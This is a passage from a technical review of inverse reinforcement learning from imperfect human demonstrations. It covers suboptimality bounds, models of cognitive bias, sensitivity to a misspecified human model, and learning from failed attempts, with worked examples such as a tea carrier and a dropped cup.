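One of the two guarantees depends on how close the demonstrators come to optimal behaviour. For any weighted mixture of demonstrators, the worst loss is at most the mixture's distance from optimal behaviour plus its average bound. In a choice between two actions, a person who takes the better one 95% of the time and has a bound of 0.05 is at a distance of 0.10 from optimal behaviour, so the worst loss is at most 0.15. A mixture's loss is the average of its members' losses, so mixing several poor performers cannot produce a good one. The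 guarantee is therefore strong only if some of the demonstrators are nearly optimal.

The other guarantee requires no such person. Call a reward function wrong if the optimal behaviour loses more than some tolerance under it, and acceptable otherwise. For each wrong function, there must be a demonstrator whose loss under some acceptable function almost reaches her bound. The optimal behaviour must also outperform her by more under the wrong function than under that acceptable one. Her loss under the wrong function then exceeds her bound, which rules the function out. If every wrong function is ruled out this way, the optimal behaviour loses at most the tolerance under any function that remains. The demonstrators can perform poorly as long as their bounds are nearly exact.

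This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a reward function puts all the reward on one state and action that the optimal behaviour never visits. The optimal behaviour earns nothing under this function, so it can't outperform any demonstrator, and no demonstrator can expose the function in the way the condition requires. The theorem therefore applies only if the tolerance is at least as large as the greatest share of time that anyone could spend on that state and action. Where a person can repeat a useless action indefinitely, that share may be close to 1, and the guarantee is very weak. The demonstrators' bounds may still exclude such a function, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

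### Results in a grid world and a language model

In practice the learner also has to pick one reward function from the set. The set always includes constant reward functions, which fit any behaviour. Kim and colleagues pick the function that gives the average demonstrator the largest advantage over a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random.

They tested this in simulation on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move a traveller from one cell to another. In one version, each of the 20 demonstrators knew the right action at only one portal, a different one for each, and moved everywhere else as if there were no portals. The learner saw 100 walks of up to 40 steps from each demonstrator. The researchers measured how much the truly optimal behaviour lost under the learned reward function, averaged over 20 random maps.

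| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The maximum-entropy method fits one reward function to everyone's behaviour, treating each demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational. When each demonstrator knows one portal, 19 out of 20 don't know about a given portal, so pooling their behaviour favours the majority's mistakes. Adding more demonstrators of the same kind barely helps. The feasible-set method instead looks for a reward function under which no demonstrator does too badly, so the one person who knows a portal constrains the answer as much as anyone else.

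In the version where knowledge accumulates, the twentieth demonstrator is optimal, so only the version with one portal per demonstrator tests learning from poor demonstrators alone. The measure also has a weakness, because a constant reward function would score a perfect zero. The comparison with a baseline policy rules out constant functions, so the low scores depend on both the bounds and the rule for picking a function.

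Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The task was answering arithmetic questions with a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained the model to score answers, then checked how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the feasible-set method chose correctly 70.2% of the time and the maximum-entropy method 32.3%, while random guessing would give 50%. The feasible-set method improved from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

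The gap between the two methods probably overstates the value of the bounds. The feasible-set method's baseline was the correct answer with every tool name replaced by "unknown". The demonstrators made this same mistake, so the baseline gave the method advance information that such answers were bad. The maximum-entropy method had to fit the demonstrators' answers without that information. The rise from 63.7% to 75.2% is better evidence that extra demonstrators help, because the baseline was the same throughout.

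### Two cases where pooling fails

Kim and colleagues also prove that pooled estimates can stay badly wrong even when the data make their own closeness guarantee arbitrarily strong. For maximum-entropy IRL, the proof uses a single choice between two actions, the first of which is truly better. One good demonstrator, with a tight bound, nearly always takes the first action, while many bad demonstrators, each with a bound of 1, always take the second. Each demonstrator's β is fixed and depends only on her bound.

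Suppose that the good demonstrator takes the first action 90% of the time and has a bound of 0.1 and a β of 5, while the bad demonstrators have a bound of 1 and a β of 1. Eleven bad demonstrators are enough to make the maximum-entropy estimate of the second action's reward at least 0.5 higher than the first's. The feasible set stays the same however many bad demonstrators there are, because a bound of 1 excludes no rewards. The good demonstrator's bound alone ensures that the second action is at most 0.11 better than the first.

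The failure depends on giving the bad demonstrators a positive β, which assumes that they usually choose the better action, when the learner has no information about how well they choose. If the estimator had assigned a β of zero to demonstrators with a bound of 1, it would not have mattered how many there were. The proof is therefore a good argument against pooling people with badly chosen values of β, but a weaker one against probabilistic methods in general, some of which estimate β from the data.

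The other case concerns methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations. There are three actions, and only the first has any value. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two usually take the second but occasionally the first, and one always takes the third. The learner is given three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the one who always takes the third action. The standard ranking formula then puts all the reward on the second action, because two of the three comparisons mostly involve it. The feasible-set method avoids this error because it has a bound of zero on the suboptimality of the demonstrator who always takes the first action.

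That bound specifies that this person is optimal, while the ranking method isn't given the fact that she did better than the two demonstrators who usually took the second action. If we add those two comparisons, the same formula puts all the reward on the first action. So the example shows that a true but incomplete ranking can mislead, but it gives the two methods different information.

### Bounds that are too tight or too loose

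Suppose the tea carrier's real penalty is *c* = 2, so crossing the rug loses her 3 units of reward. A learner whose bound is too tight, because it assumes that crossing loses her at most 2, will conclude that *c* is between 1 and 1.67, which excludes the truth. The set isn't empty, so the learner can't detect the mistake from it. Further demonstrations can't restore the true value, because they can only remove values from the feasible set. A Bayesian learner with a mistaken likelihood could still recover if later evidence strongly favored the true value.

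Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them, while checking how well the learned reward function performs and how badly it violates the constraints. This works for engineers who can recognise good performance, but it is less help to a learner that is trying to find out what a person values, since it has no independent measure of success. In both experiments, they set every bound to 0.1, including in the grid world where one demonstrator knew a single portal and another knew all 20.

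Loose bounds are safe but may exclude very little. On the scale that Kim and colleagues use, nobody's return can exceed the largest single reward. So with a bound of 0.1, any reward function that gives no state-action pair more than 0.1 passes, whatever the demonstrators did. Spreading the reward evenly over the grid world's 2,000 state-action pairs would give each one 0.0005, far below the bound, so a great many functions pass. The choice among them must have depended heavily on the comparison with a baseline policy.

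In the extreme case, the learner knows only that the demonstrator failed completely. The only safe upper bound on the demonstrator's loss is then 1, which every reward function satisfies, so the attempt doesn't narrow the set of possible rewards, even if a human observer could have learned a lot from it.

A lower bound on the loss can narrow the set much further. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set for an expert whose loss lies in a known range, and Poiani and colleagues work out what a lower bound implies when the learner can also watch an optimal expert. In their two-action example, suppose the person who took A2 is known to have lost at least 0.8. Then *r*(A1) − *r*(A2) is at least 0.8, and only 0.02 of the square remains, compared with 0.18 when she lost at most 0.2. With lower bounds, people who do very badly are the most informative. Any lower bound above zero also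 excludes constant reward functions, which no upper bound can do.

Lower bounds are harder to use when there is no optimal expert. An upper bound means that no alternative would have been much better than what the person did, and each alternative gives a linear inequality. A lower bound means that at least one alternative would have been much better, but it doesn't identify which one, so the feasible set no longer has the simple shape that linear programming needs. Kim and colleagues also allow the more specific constraint that one demonstrator did better than another by at least a given margin. This is a single linear inequality, and it lets a failure count as evidence if someone can say which other attempt was better and by how much.

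## Systematic errors, modelled rightly and wrongly

Random errors average out over many demonstrations, but systematic errors don't, because they go in the same direction every time. If the tea carrier sometimes misjudges a step at random, she still takes her best route more often than any other. Someone who never thinks more than a few steps ahead takes the same wrong turning on every walk, and a learner that treats the turning as her best choice grows more confident in the wrong reward function each time it sees her.

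Psychologists and economists have documented many systematic errors. People give too much weight to immediate rewards, expect to be lucky, overestimate their control over chance events and act on false beliefs. The Boltzmann formula covers none of these, because it makes the best action the most probable in every state.

### A bias as a change to the planning equation

A perfect planner can find her best policy by working out the value V(*s*) of each state, which is the highest expected return she can get from there. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

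V(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*)]

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. She can solve the equation by starting with a guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues represent each bias as a change to one part of this procedure.

| Bias | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Replace the maximum with a weighted average that favours better actions | She sometimes takes worse actions |
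| Illusion of control | Raise each P to the power *n* and rescale | If *n* is above 1, likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Optimism | Multiply each P by exp(ω(*r* + γV)) and rescale | If ω is above 0, good outcomes seem likelier (below 0, bad ones do) |
| Prospect bias | Replace a gain *x* with log(1 + *x*) and a loss *x* with −*c* log(1 + *x*) | Large amounts count for less than they should, and a high *c* makes losses loom larger |
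| Extremal bias | Replace *r* + γV with the larger of *r* and (1 − α)*r* + αV | She cares about the best moment more than the total |
| Myopic discounting | Lower γ | Later rewards count for less |
| Limited horizon | Apply the equation only *h* times | She ignores everything more than *h* steps away |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace *r* + γV with (*r* + V)/(1 + *k*V) | She discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

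Optimism is one such change that can mislead a learner. Suppose a short cut over a wet tile is worth 2 to the tea carrier if she stays upright, but she slips one time in five, and a slip is worth −10. Going round is worth 0. The short cut has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so a perfect planner would go round. With ω = 0.1, she puts the chance of slipping at 7% instead of 20%, and the short cut seems to be worth about 1.2, so she takes it every time. A learner that assumes she is a perfect planner concludes that a slip is no worse than −8 for her.

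A learner with the right model avoids that mistake, but it learns nothing about how much the optimist would mind slipping. The worse a slip would be, the less likely she thinks it is, so she would cross however much she minded. Her bias removes information about her reward function, though other biases add it.

### When a biased person reveals more

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each of these biases, because a real person's reward function is unknown and so can't be used to check a learner's answer. They gave the learner the bias and its exact strength, then scored the learner by how much probability it assigned to the true reward function.

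In the first environment, the set of small random decision problems described earlier, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better after 30 steps of behaviour than it did with a perfect planner. Optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best results, followed by "illusion of control" with *n* = 0.1 and then Boltzmann noise. Despite its name, "illusion of control" at this setting makes the person underrate her control, because raising probabilities to the power 0.1 makes all the outcomes seem almost equally likely. The comparison uses the best strength for each bias, so it shows that some amount of bias can help, but many strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

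The results were similar in a second environment, a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, where the reason is easier to see. In one layout, the far reward is worth 4 and the near one either 0 or 1. A perfect planner walks round a hole to the far reward in both cases, so her route doesn't reveal what the near one is worth. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the near reward only if it is worth 1. She collects less reward, but an observer can tell which of the two reward functions she has.

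The third environment was a driving simulator. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are going more slowly than she would like to. The learner has to infer how much she cares about speed, starting from four equally probable answers, or 2 bits of uncertainty. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars however much she cares about speed. If she plans only three or five steps ahead and cares enough about speed, she swerves off the road to overtake.

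| Steps planned ahead | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.01 |

These figures, converted here from nats to bits, fit the explanation well. Two kinds of behaviour can carry at most 1 bit, and they carry 0.81 bits if only one of the four answers makes the driver swerve. But the figures depend on some generous assumptions. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned. Her driving involved no randomness, so the researchers also had to invent a likelihood to apply Bayes' rule.

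Chan and colleagues express the general point as mutual information, the amount by which knowing a person's policy reduces uncertainty about her reward function θ:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

H(θ) is the learner's uncertainty about the reward function before it knows the policy, and H(θ | policy) is its average uncertainty afterwards. The mutual information is zero if a perfect planner behaves the same way under every candidate reward function, and highest when every candidate produces a different policy. With three states and two actions there are eight deterministic policies, so a person who behaved oddly enough could follow a different one for each of eight reward functions and reveal 3 bits, while a perfect planner might reveal none. Chan and colleagues say such a person is contrived, but the example shows that behaving well and being informative are different aims.

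Behaviour therefore reveals the reward function by changing when the reward function does. Irrationality can cause this, but so can a change of circumstances, even for a perfectly rational person, as the longer detour did for the tea carrier. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reaches a related result for people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. The more uncertain the decisions, the easier it is to identify how a person trades one kind of mistake against another. This uncertainty also makes it possible to identify the exact trade-off of someone who decides suboptimally.

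### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an everyday example of one such bias, in which someone smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in a simpler form than the one in the table. A reward that is *d* steps or days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1 and a delay in days, $110 after 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 after 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). But on the 30th day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55, so the person switches to the $100. A "naive" person doesn't foresee such switches, while a "sophisticated" person does and plans around them.

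In their main example, a person passes a nearby donut shop on her way to a vegetarian café, but then turns into another branch of the same donut shop. A perfect planner who preferred donuts would have gone to the nearer branch, and one who preferred the café would have kept walking.

A learner that allows for naive temptation can explain why she sets out for the café but gives in to the donut on the way. In an invented example, the donut is worth 6, the café is worth *v*, and *k* = 1. At her starting point, the nearer donut branch is four steps away and the café is nine. The donut seems to be worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the café *v*/10, so she sets out for the café only if *v* is above 12. Five steps later she reaches a turning where the other branch is one step away and the café is four. The donut now seems to be worth 6/2 = 3 and the café *v*/5, so she gives in only if *v* is below 15. Her lapse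 therefore puts *v* between 12 and 15. If she had walked on to the café, the learner could infer only that *v* was at least 15.

Temptation is also a less likely explanation because it would produce this walk only for a narrow range of values. She may instead have been unaware of the nearer branch, or have preferred the other one. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the walk without telling them anything about her tastes or knowledge, they gave false beliefs and plain preferences as explanations more often than temptation, and the researchers' model also rated those explanations higher. In another case, a sophisticated person takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the donuts. If a noodle shop on that route is closed, she may instead have set out for noodles, not knowing the shop was closed.

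Evans and colleagues then combined three outings. The person ended up with donuts on two of them and took the long way to the café on the third. A model without temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The model with temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. About half of the 50 people who saw the same outings also thought she preferred the café (54%, with a margin of error of 7 points). A learner that counts choices can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that allows for temptation, but the experiment cannot show which is right, because the person was fictional and the standard of comparison was other people's opinion.

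### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This hurt the learner's inference much more than any difference between correctly modelled biases did. In some cases, the learner gave the true reward function a lower probability after seeing the person's behaviour than before.

In the icy grid, for example, a person who can see only four steps ahead walks to the near reward because she can't see the far one. A learner that assumes she considered both infers that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one. It treats her behaviour as strong evidence about the far reward, although her behaviour provides none.

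The learner could avoid most of this harm with an imperfect model. When it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better when it confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, treating a limited horizon as heavy discounting or the reverse. These results come from small problems in which the true reward function was always one of a few candidates. Learning the type of bias from behaviour alone is a separate and harder problem.

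More demonstrations can make a learner less accurate when its model of the demonstrator is wrong. In the robot-arm experiment mentioned earlier, from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), extra demonstrations moved the learner's starting belief away from the truth. The learner did worse with three demonstrations than with one, though still better than with none. It multiplied the Boltzmann likelihoods of the demonstrations, so a flaw that all three shared counted three times. Poor demonstration quality is a plausible explanation, but Bıyık and colleagues did not vary quality separately, and the "demonstrator" was a planning program that used the true reward function.

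They also worked with 15 real people, many of whom struggled to steer a robot arm from a keyboard. Each gave five demonstrations to a Bayesian IRL learner that assumed noisy but near-optimal behaviour. In many tests the resulting robot didn't even reach for the goal. In several cases it had learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that, when the obstacle stood closer than before, no reward outweighed the risk of approaching it. Participants judged that a version using one demonstration and 15 comparisons between pairs of movements did better. The researchers also suspected that the learner had seen too few situations, so poor steering may not fully explain the failures.

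Even skilled demonstrators can mislead a learner. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A learner that copied the values implied by their own driving would consistently make the car less timid than they want.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is far from the one the learner infers.

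In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If her reward parameter θ is near 0, she prefers low numbers, and if it is near 1, she prefers high ones. Suppose θ is near 0, but she greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The learner sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. Because the interval is tiny, her overall behaviour barely differs from the learner's model of it.

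Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person has to be wrong at exactly the actions that the learner happens to see. They prove a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires the fit between the learner's model and the data to fall away steadily on both sides of a single best θ. Then

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/*c*) × D

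D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those the model predicts for her true θ. It is zero if they match and grows as they differ more. The constant *c* measures how sharply the model's fit worsens as θ moves away from its best-fitting value.

With unlimited data, the learner picks a wrong θ only because it fits the behaviour better than the true one does. The wrong θ can't fit better by more than D, because no model fits better than the person's real probabilities. Since the fit falls away at a rate of at least *c*, two values of θ that fit almost equally well can't be far apart.

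The condition can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up might have a low θ or a high one, so the likelihood of θ has no single peak. Even where the condition holds, the bound can be loose. For a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 and two options whose values differ by at most 5, *c* is about 0.0066, so the bound allows a squared error of up to about 300 times D.

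For a learner that is wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

Here γ₁ is the learner's discount factor and γ₂ is the person's. In a grid world with five actions and a largest reward of 3, as in one of their experiments, discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97 give a limit of 500. A model that gave a probability of only 1% to something the person always did would have a divergence of 4.6, so this limit rules out almost nothing. The formula shows that the error must go to zero as the discount factors converge, but it gives little information about how fast.

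The experiments are therefore better evidence of stability than the theorem. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, people with false beliefs about their surroundings and people still learning the task. In each case, a small error in the model went with a small error in θ. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers fitted a policy to these recordings, and as they mixed more of it into the learner's model, the learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. But the learner had only one number to find, and each change moved its model straight towards the truth. Real attempts to improve a model may not do that.

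### Errors that more data cannot cure

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has unlimited data and knows the person's exact policy. They work out which errors in its model of the person are harmless by two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies the same way.

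A learner that assumes optimal behaviour can't tolerate any error by either standard. A Boltzmann learner always correctly identifies the best policies if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action sometimes. Her mistakes can follow any pattern within that limit. Errors count as systematic, rather than as slips, when the best action is no longer the most common one, as with the short-sighted driver and the donut eater.

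By the stricter standard, a Boltzmann learner tolerates only a wrong β. If it thinks the person is twice as careful as she is, all its reward differences come out at half their true size, which leaves every ranking and every trade-off unchanged. (Pooling people with different unknown βs is another matter, as the last section showed.)

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong picture of how actions lead to outcomes. Potential shaping explains the problem with discounting. Suppose the tea carrier's discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. The learner can add 0.9Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to its inferred reward function, where Φ is 1,000 in the hallway and zero elsewhere. Under the learner's model, this addition doesn't affect behaviour, so no data can rule it out. But with the tea carrier's real discount factor, the terms no longer cancel, and every step that ends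 in the hallway earns an extra (0.9 − 0.89) × 1,000 = 10, half the value of delivering the tea. If Φ were a million there, a robot that planned with this reward function and her discount factor would stand in the hallway for ever. A smaller error in the discount factor needs a larger Φ to do the same harm, but the data don't limit how large Φ can be.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the two all-or-nothing standards with a distance between 0 and 1. The distance is zero when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and it ignores differences of scale. If a standard model has even a slightly wrong discount factor, or makes small errors about how actions lead to outcomes, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022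 that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward function.

They also prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann formula, can guarantee any distance below 1 when the observed policy is slightly off. This is partly because people with very weak preferences all behave alike. With β = 1, someone who values tea at 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses tea 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

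### Whether the findings conflict

Hong and colleagues would count that reversal as a very small error, since the inferred difference in value is out by only 0.02. On Skalse and Abate's distance it is the largest error possible. Each measure suits a different purpose. If the learner will only ever serve this person tea or coffee, the mistake makes almost no difference to her. But raw distance can understate serious mistakes, because small differences in reward at each step can add up over a long task, and a robot that maximises a reward with the wrong sign will pursue the wrong thing as hard as it can.

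The two groups also make different assumptions about ambiguity. Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, which strong log-concavity guarantees for the learner's model. This excludes the hallway bonus, because the fit stays the same however large Φ becomes. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function unless something rules it out, but they accept that considering fewer candidates could remove some of their negative results. For instance, if the person is known to value only a single event, a wrong discount factor doesn't harm the learner's choice of best policies. The candidates must still include the true reward function, and nobody knows how to draw up such a list for a person's values.

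So the theorems don't contradict each other. Chan and colleagues measure how much a person's behaviour could reveal to a learner that understands her errors. Hong and colleagues show that a learner with few unknowns can usually tolerate a slightly wrong model of that behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that this tolerance comes from restrictions on the reward function, not from the behaviour. The researchers still disagree about how often the bad cases arise. Hong and colleagues think their worst case is unlikely, while Skalse and Abate see a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people value. The optimistic view has better evidence when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but the warnings apply more strongly to values in general, where the set of candidate reward functions is open-ended and nobody can measure a person's discount factor exactly.

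More recent work has changed the methods but done less to settle this dispute. *MAVRL*, from 2026, still interprets demonstrations with the Boltzmann formula. The suboptimality bounds of Kim and colleagues, from the same year, apply whether the loss comes from haste, optimism or a false belief, so the learner doesn't need to model the error. But the learner then can't use the direction in which a short-sighted person errs, so it loses the extra information that Chan and colleagues found.

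## Three ways to read a failed demonstration

A limit on how much return someone lost doesn't help when they failed completely, yet people can often tell at a glance what a failed attempt was meant to achieve. Suppose a woman carries a cup across a kitchen, and a moment later it is lying on the floor below a hook. Most people would guess that she was trying to hang it up.

A learner could interpret the fall in three ways. It could assume that she wanted the cup on the floor. It could assume only that she didn't want it there. Or it could treat the fall as a failed attempt at something else, and work out which goal would most often leave a cup in that spot.

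### A cup below a hook

Suppose she might want the cup on the hook, in the sink or on the floor. The learner starts with a probability of 0.495 for the hook, 0.495 for the sink and 0.01 for the floor, since few people keep cups there. It also needs the probability that a cup meant for each place would end up below the hook. That is 0.20 for the hook (she misses one time in five), 0.01 for the sink and 0.90 for the floor.

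| Where she wants the cup | Assume she wanted the outcome | Assume she didn't want it | Infer where she was aiming | Infer her aim, knowing that she failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Sink | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Floor | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

A learner that assumes she makes no mistakes must conclude that she wanted the cup on the floor. One that assumes only that the outcome was unwanted rules out the floor but cannot choose between the hook and the sink. A third uses Bayes' rule to infer her aim, giving the hook, sink and floor relative weights of 0.099, 0.00495 and 0.009.

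If someone then tells the learner that she failed, the learner can rule out the floor as her goal, and the probability of the hook rises from 0.88 to 0.95. Without the likelihoods, the same information would have raised it only from 0.495 to 0.50. Where the cup landed favours the hook over the sink by 20 to 1, and a "failed" label can't provide that evidence.

The inferred goal depends on how often she misses. If she missed the hook only once in a hundred tries, a cup below it would be no more probable if her goal were the hook than if it were the sink, and the floor would become the most likely goal, with probability 0.48. A learner can infer what people were trying to do from their failures only if its model makes failure probable enough.

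Repeated failures can also change which goal is more likely, because somebody who keeps getting the same result may well want it. If three cups in a row land in the same spot, and the misses are independent, the probability that the hook is the goal falls to 0.35 and the probability that the floor is the goal rises to 0.65. But the misses may share a cause, such as a hook too short for the handle, and then the second and third cups add much less evidence.

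The fall is evidence here only because the learner didn't see what she did with her hand. If the learner had watched her reach for the hook and let go, the fall would depend only on luck, and its probability would cancel out of the likelihood ratio.

### Why the cup fell

The likelihoods also depend on why a person fails. If she lacks skill, her hand goes roughly where she wants it, so her misses tend to cluster around the goal, and the learner can look for the goal near the failure. If she always reaches too low, the learner should look above the places she reached.

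She may instead have a false belief. Suppose the hook is loose and drops every cup, but she doesn't know that. Her movement would have worked with a sound hook, so it is as informative as a success if the learner judges it by what she believed. A learner that assumes she knew about the hook would conclude that she hung the cup there to break it.

If she failed through bad luck, such as someone jogging her elbow, what she did before the jog is still evidence about her goal. Where the cup landed may be very weak evidence, because a jogged cup could land anywhere.

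The last possibility is that she dropped the cup on purpose, to show a child what not to do with it. She did what she meant to do, so in one sense the demonstration didn't fail. She would have dropped the cup in the same place whether cups belong on the hook or in the sink, so the likelihoods are equal and the learner should leave the two equally probable. In this case the learner should assume only that the outcome is unwanted, but in the other cases that assumption discards most of the evidence. Mistaking a deliberate warning for an honest miss is just as bad, because the learner becomes 95% sure that cups belong on the hook when the drop gives no evidence for it.

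### Learning from attempts labelled as failures

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) assume that a failed outcome is unwanted. To their knowledge, their IRL method was the first to learn from successes and failures together. Earlier methods had treated failures as noise and filtered them out. They point out that anyone can say whether a particular drive went well, even though nobody can write down a full reward function for driving a car.

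They describe each trajectory by its features, such as the number of steps on a rug or whether the tea arrived, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL looks for the most random policy whose average feature counts match those of the demonstrations. For each feature *k*, let *m* be the average count under the learner's policy, *s* the average in the successes and *f* the average in the failures. The new method maximises

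H(π) + Σ θₖ*z*ₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²

subject to *m*ₖ = *s*ₖ and *z*ₖ = *m*ₖ − *f*ₖ for every feature

H(π) measures how random the policy is, and *z* is the difference between the policy and the failures. The best choice of θₖ is *z*ₖ/λ, so the two extra terms add a bonus of *z*ₖ²/(2λ) for each feature on which the policy differs from the failures. A smaller λ gives the failures more weight.

The solution gives each feature a reward weight with two parts, *u* and *v*. In every round, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights, measures its feature counts and updates both parts:

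*u*ₖ ← *u*ₖ − α(*m*ₖ − *s*ₖ)

*v*ₖ = (*m*ₖ − *f*ₖ)/λ

The first update, with step size α, raises the reward for anything the successes contain more of than the learner's policy does. The second lowers the reward for anything the failures contain more of than the policy does. For example, suppose the policy averages one step on the rug, the failed walks average three, and λ is 2. Then *v* is −1 for the rug. If the next policy avoids the rug, *v* falls to −1.5. If the policy and the failed walks both always deliver the tea, the difference is zero, so the failures don't lower the reward for delivering it. Shiarlis and colleagues wanted this property because an observer often can't tell whether an attempt was wrong in every respect or in only one.

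The bonus rewards a difference in either direction. If the policy walked on the rug more than the failures did, *v* would be positive and would encourage it to walk there even more. The label "failed" therefore means only "be different from this", and the direction has to come from the successes. Matching the successes is a strict constraint, so it takes priority over differing from the failures, which is only a preference. The failures also have little influence at first, because λ starts high and then falls. Shiarlis and colleagues chose this schedule mainly to keep the weights from swinging back and forth.

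The label therefore indicates that something went wrong, but the learner can attribute the failure only to the features it has. If spills happen only when the mug is full and the tile is wet, a weighted sum of "full mug" and "wet tile" can't single out the combination unless the designer adds a feature for it. And if everyone who failed happened to be wearing slippers, the learner may penalize slippers.

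In the first experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a target on a grid while an obstacle moved. The successful demonstrations came from a policy that was optimal for one reward function, and the failed ones came from a policy that was optimal for another.

| Scenario | The successful robot wants to | The failing robot wants to |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle |
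| Overlapping | Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle and reach the target |
| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle |

In all three scenarios, Shiarlis and colleagues found that the learner scored higher on the successful robot's reward function when it also had the failed demonstrations. In the overlapping scenario, it still headed for the target, even though the failing robot had also done so. In the complementary scenario, only the failed demonstrations contained information about the obstacle, and the learner avoided it better than the successful robot had.

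Failed demonstrations can still be informative when successes are plentiful, because a robot can pass an obstacle safely many times without showing how bad a collision would be. In the contrasting scenario, Shiarlis and colleagues increased the starting positions for successes from 5 to 2,000 while keeping 5 for failures, and the new method still had its advantage. This may be because ordinary IRL learned much the same reward for the area around the obstacle as for its surroundings, while the new method learned a clearly lower one.

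They also used data from a real telepresence robot, which has to approach one person without bothering others. An expert drove it successfully 47 times. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Since nobody knew the true reward function, the researchers ran ordinary IRL on each set of drives, treated the two resulting reward functions as the true ones and generated new demonstrations from them. The new method came closer than ordinary IRL to the reward function learned from the successful drives. But this tests whether the method can recover a reward function that another IRL algorithm produced, which is much easier than recovering what the driver valued.

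The simulated failures came from skilfully pursuing a bad goal, and the driver failed deliberately, so none of these failures came from someone trying to do well. These are the cases in which it is right to assume only that the outcome was unwanted. Shiarlis and colleagues motivate their method partly with the example of people who learn to drive by trial and error, but their experiments don't include any such people.

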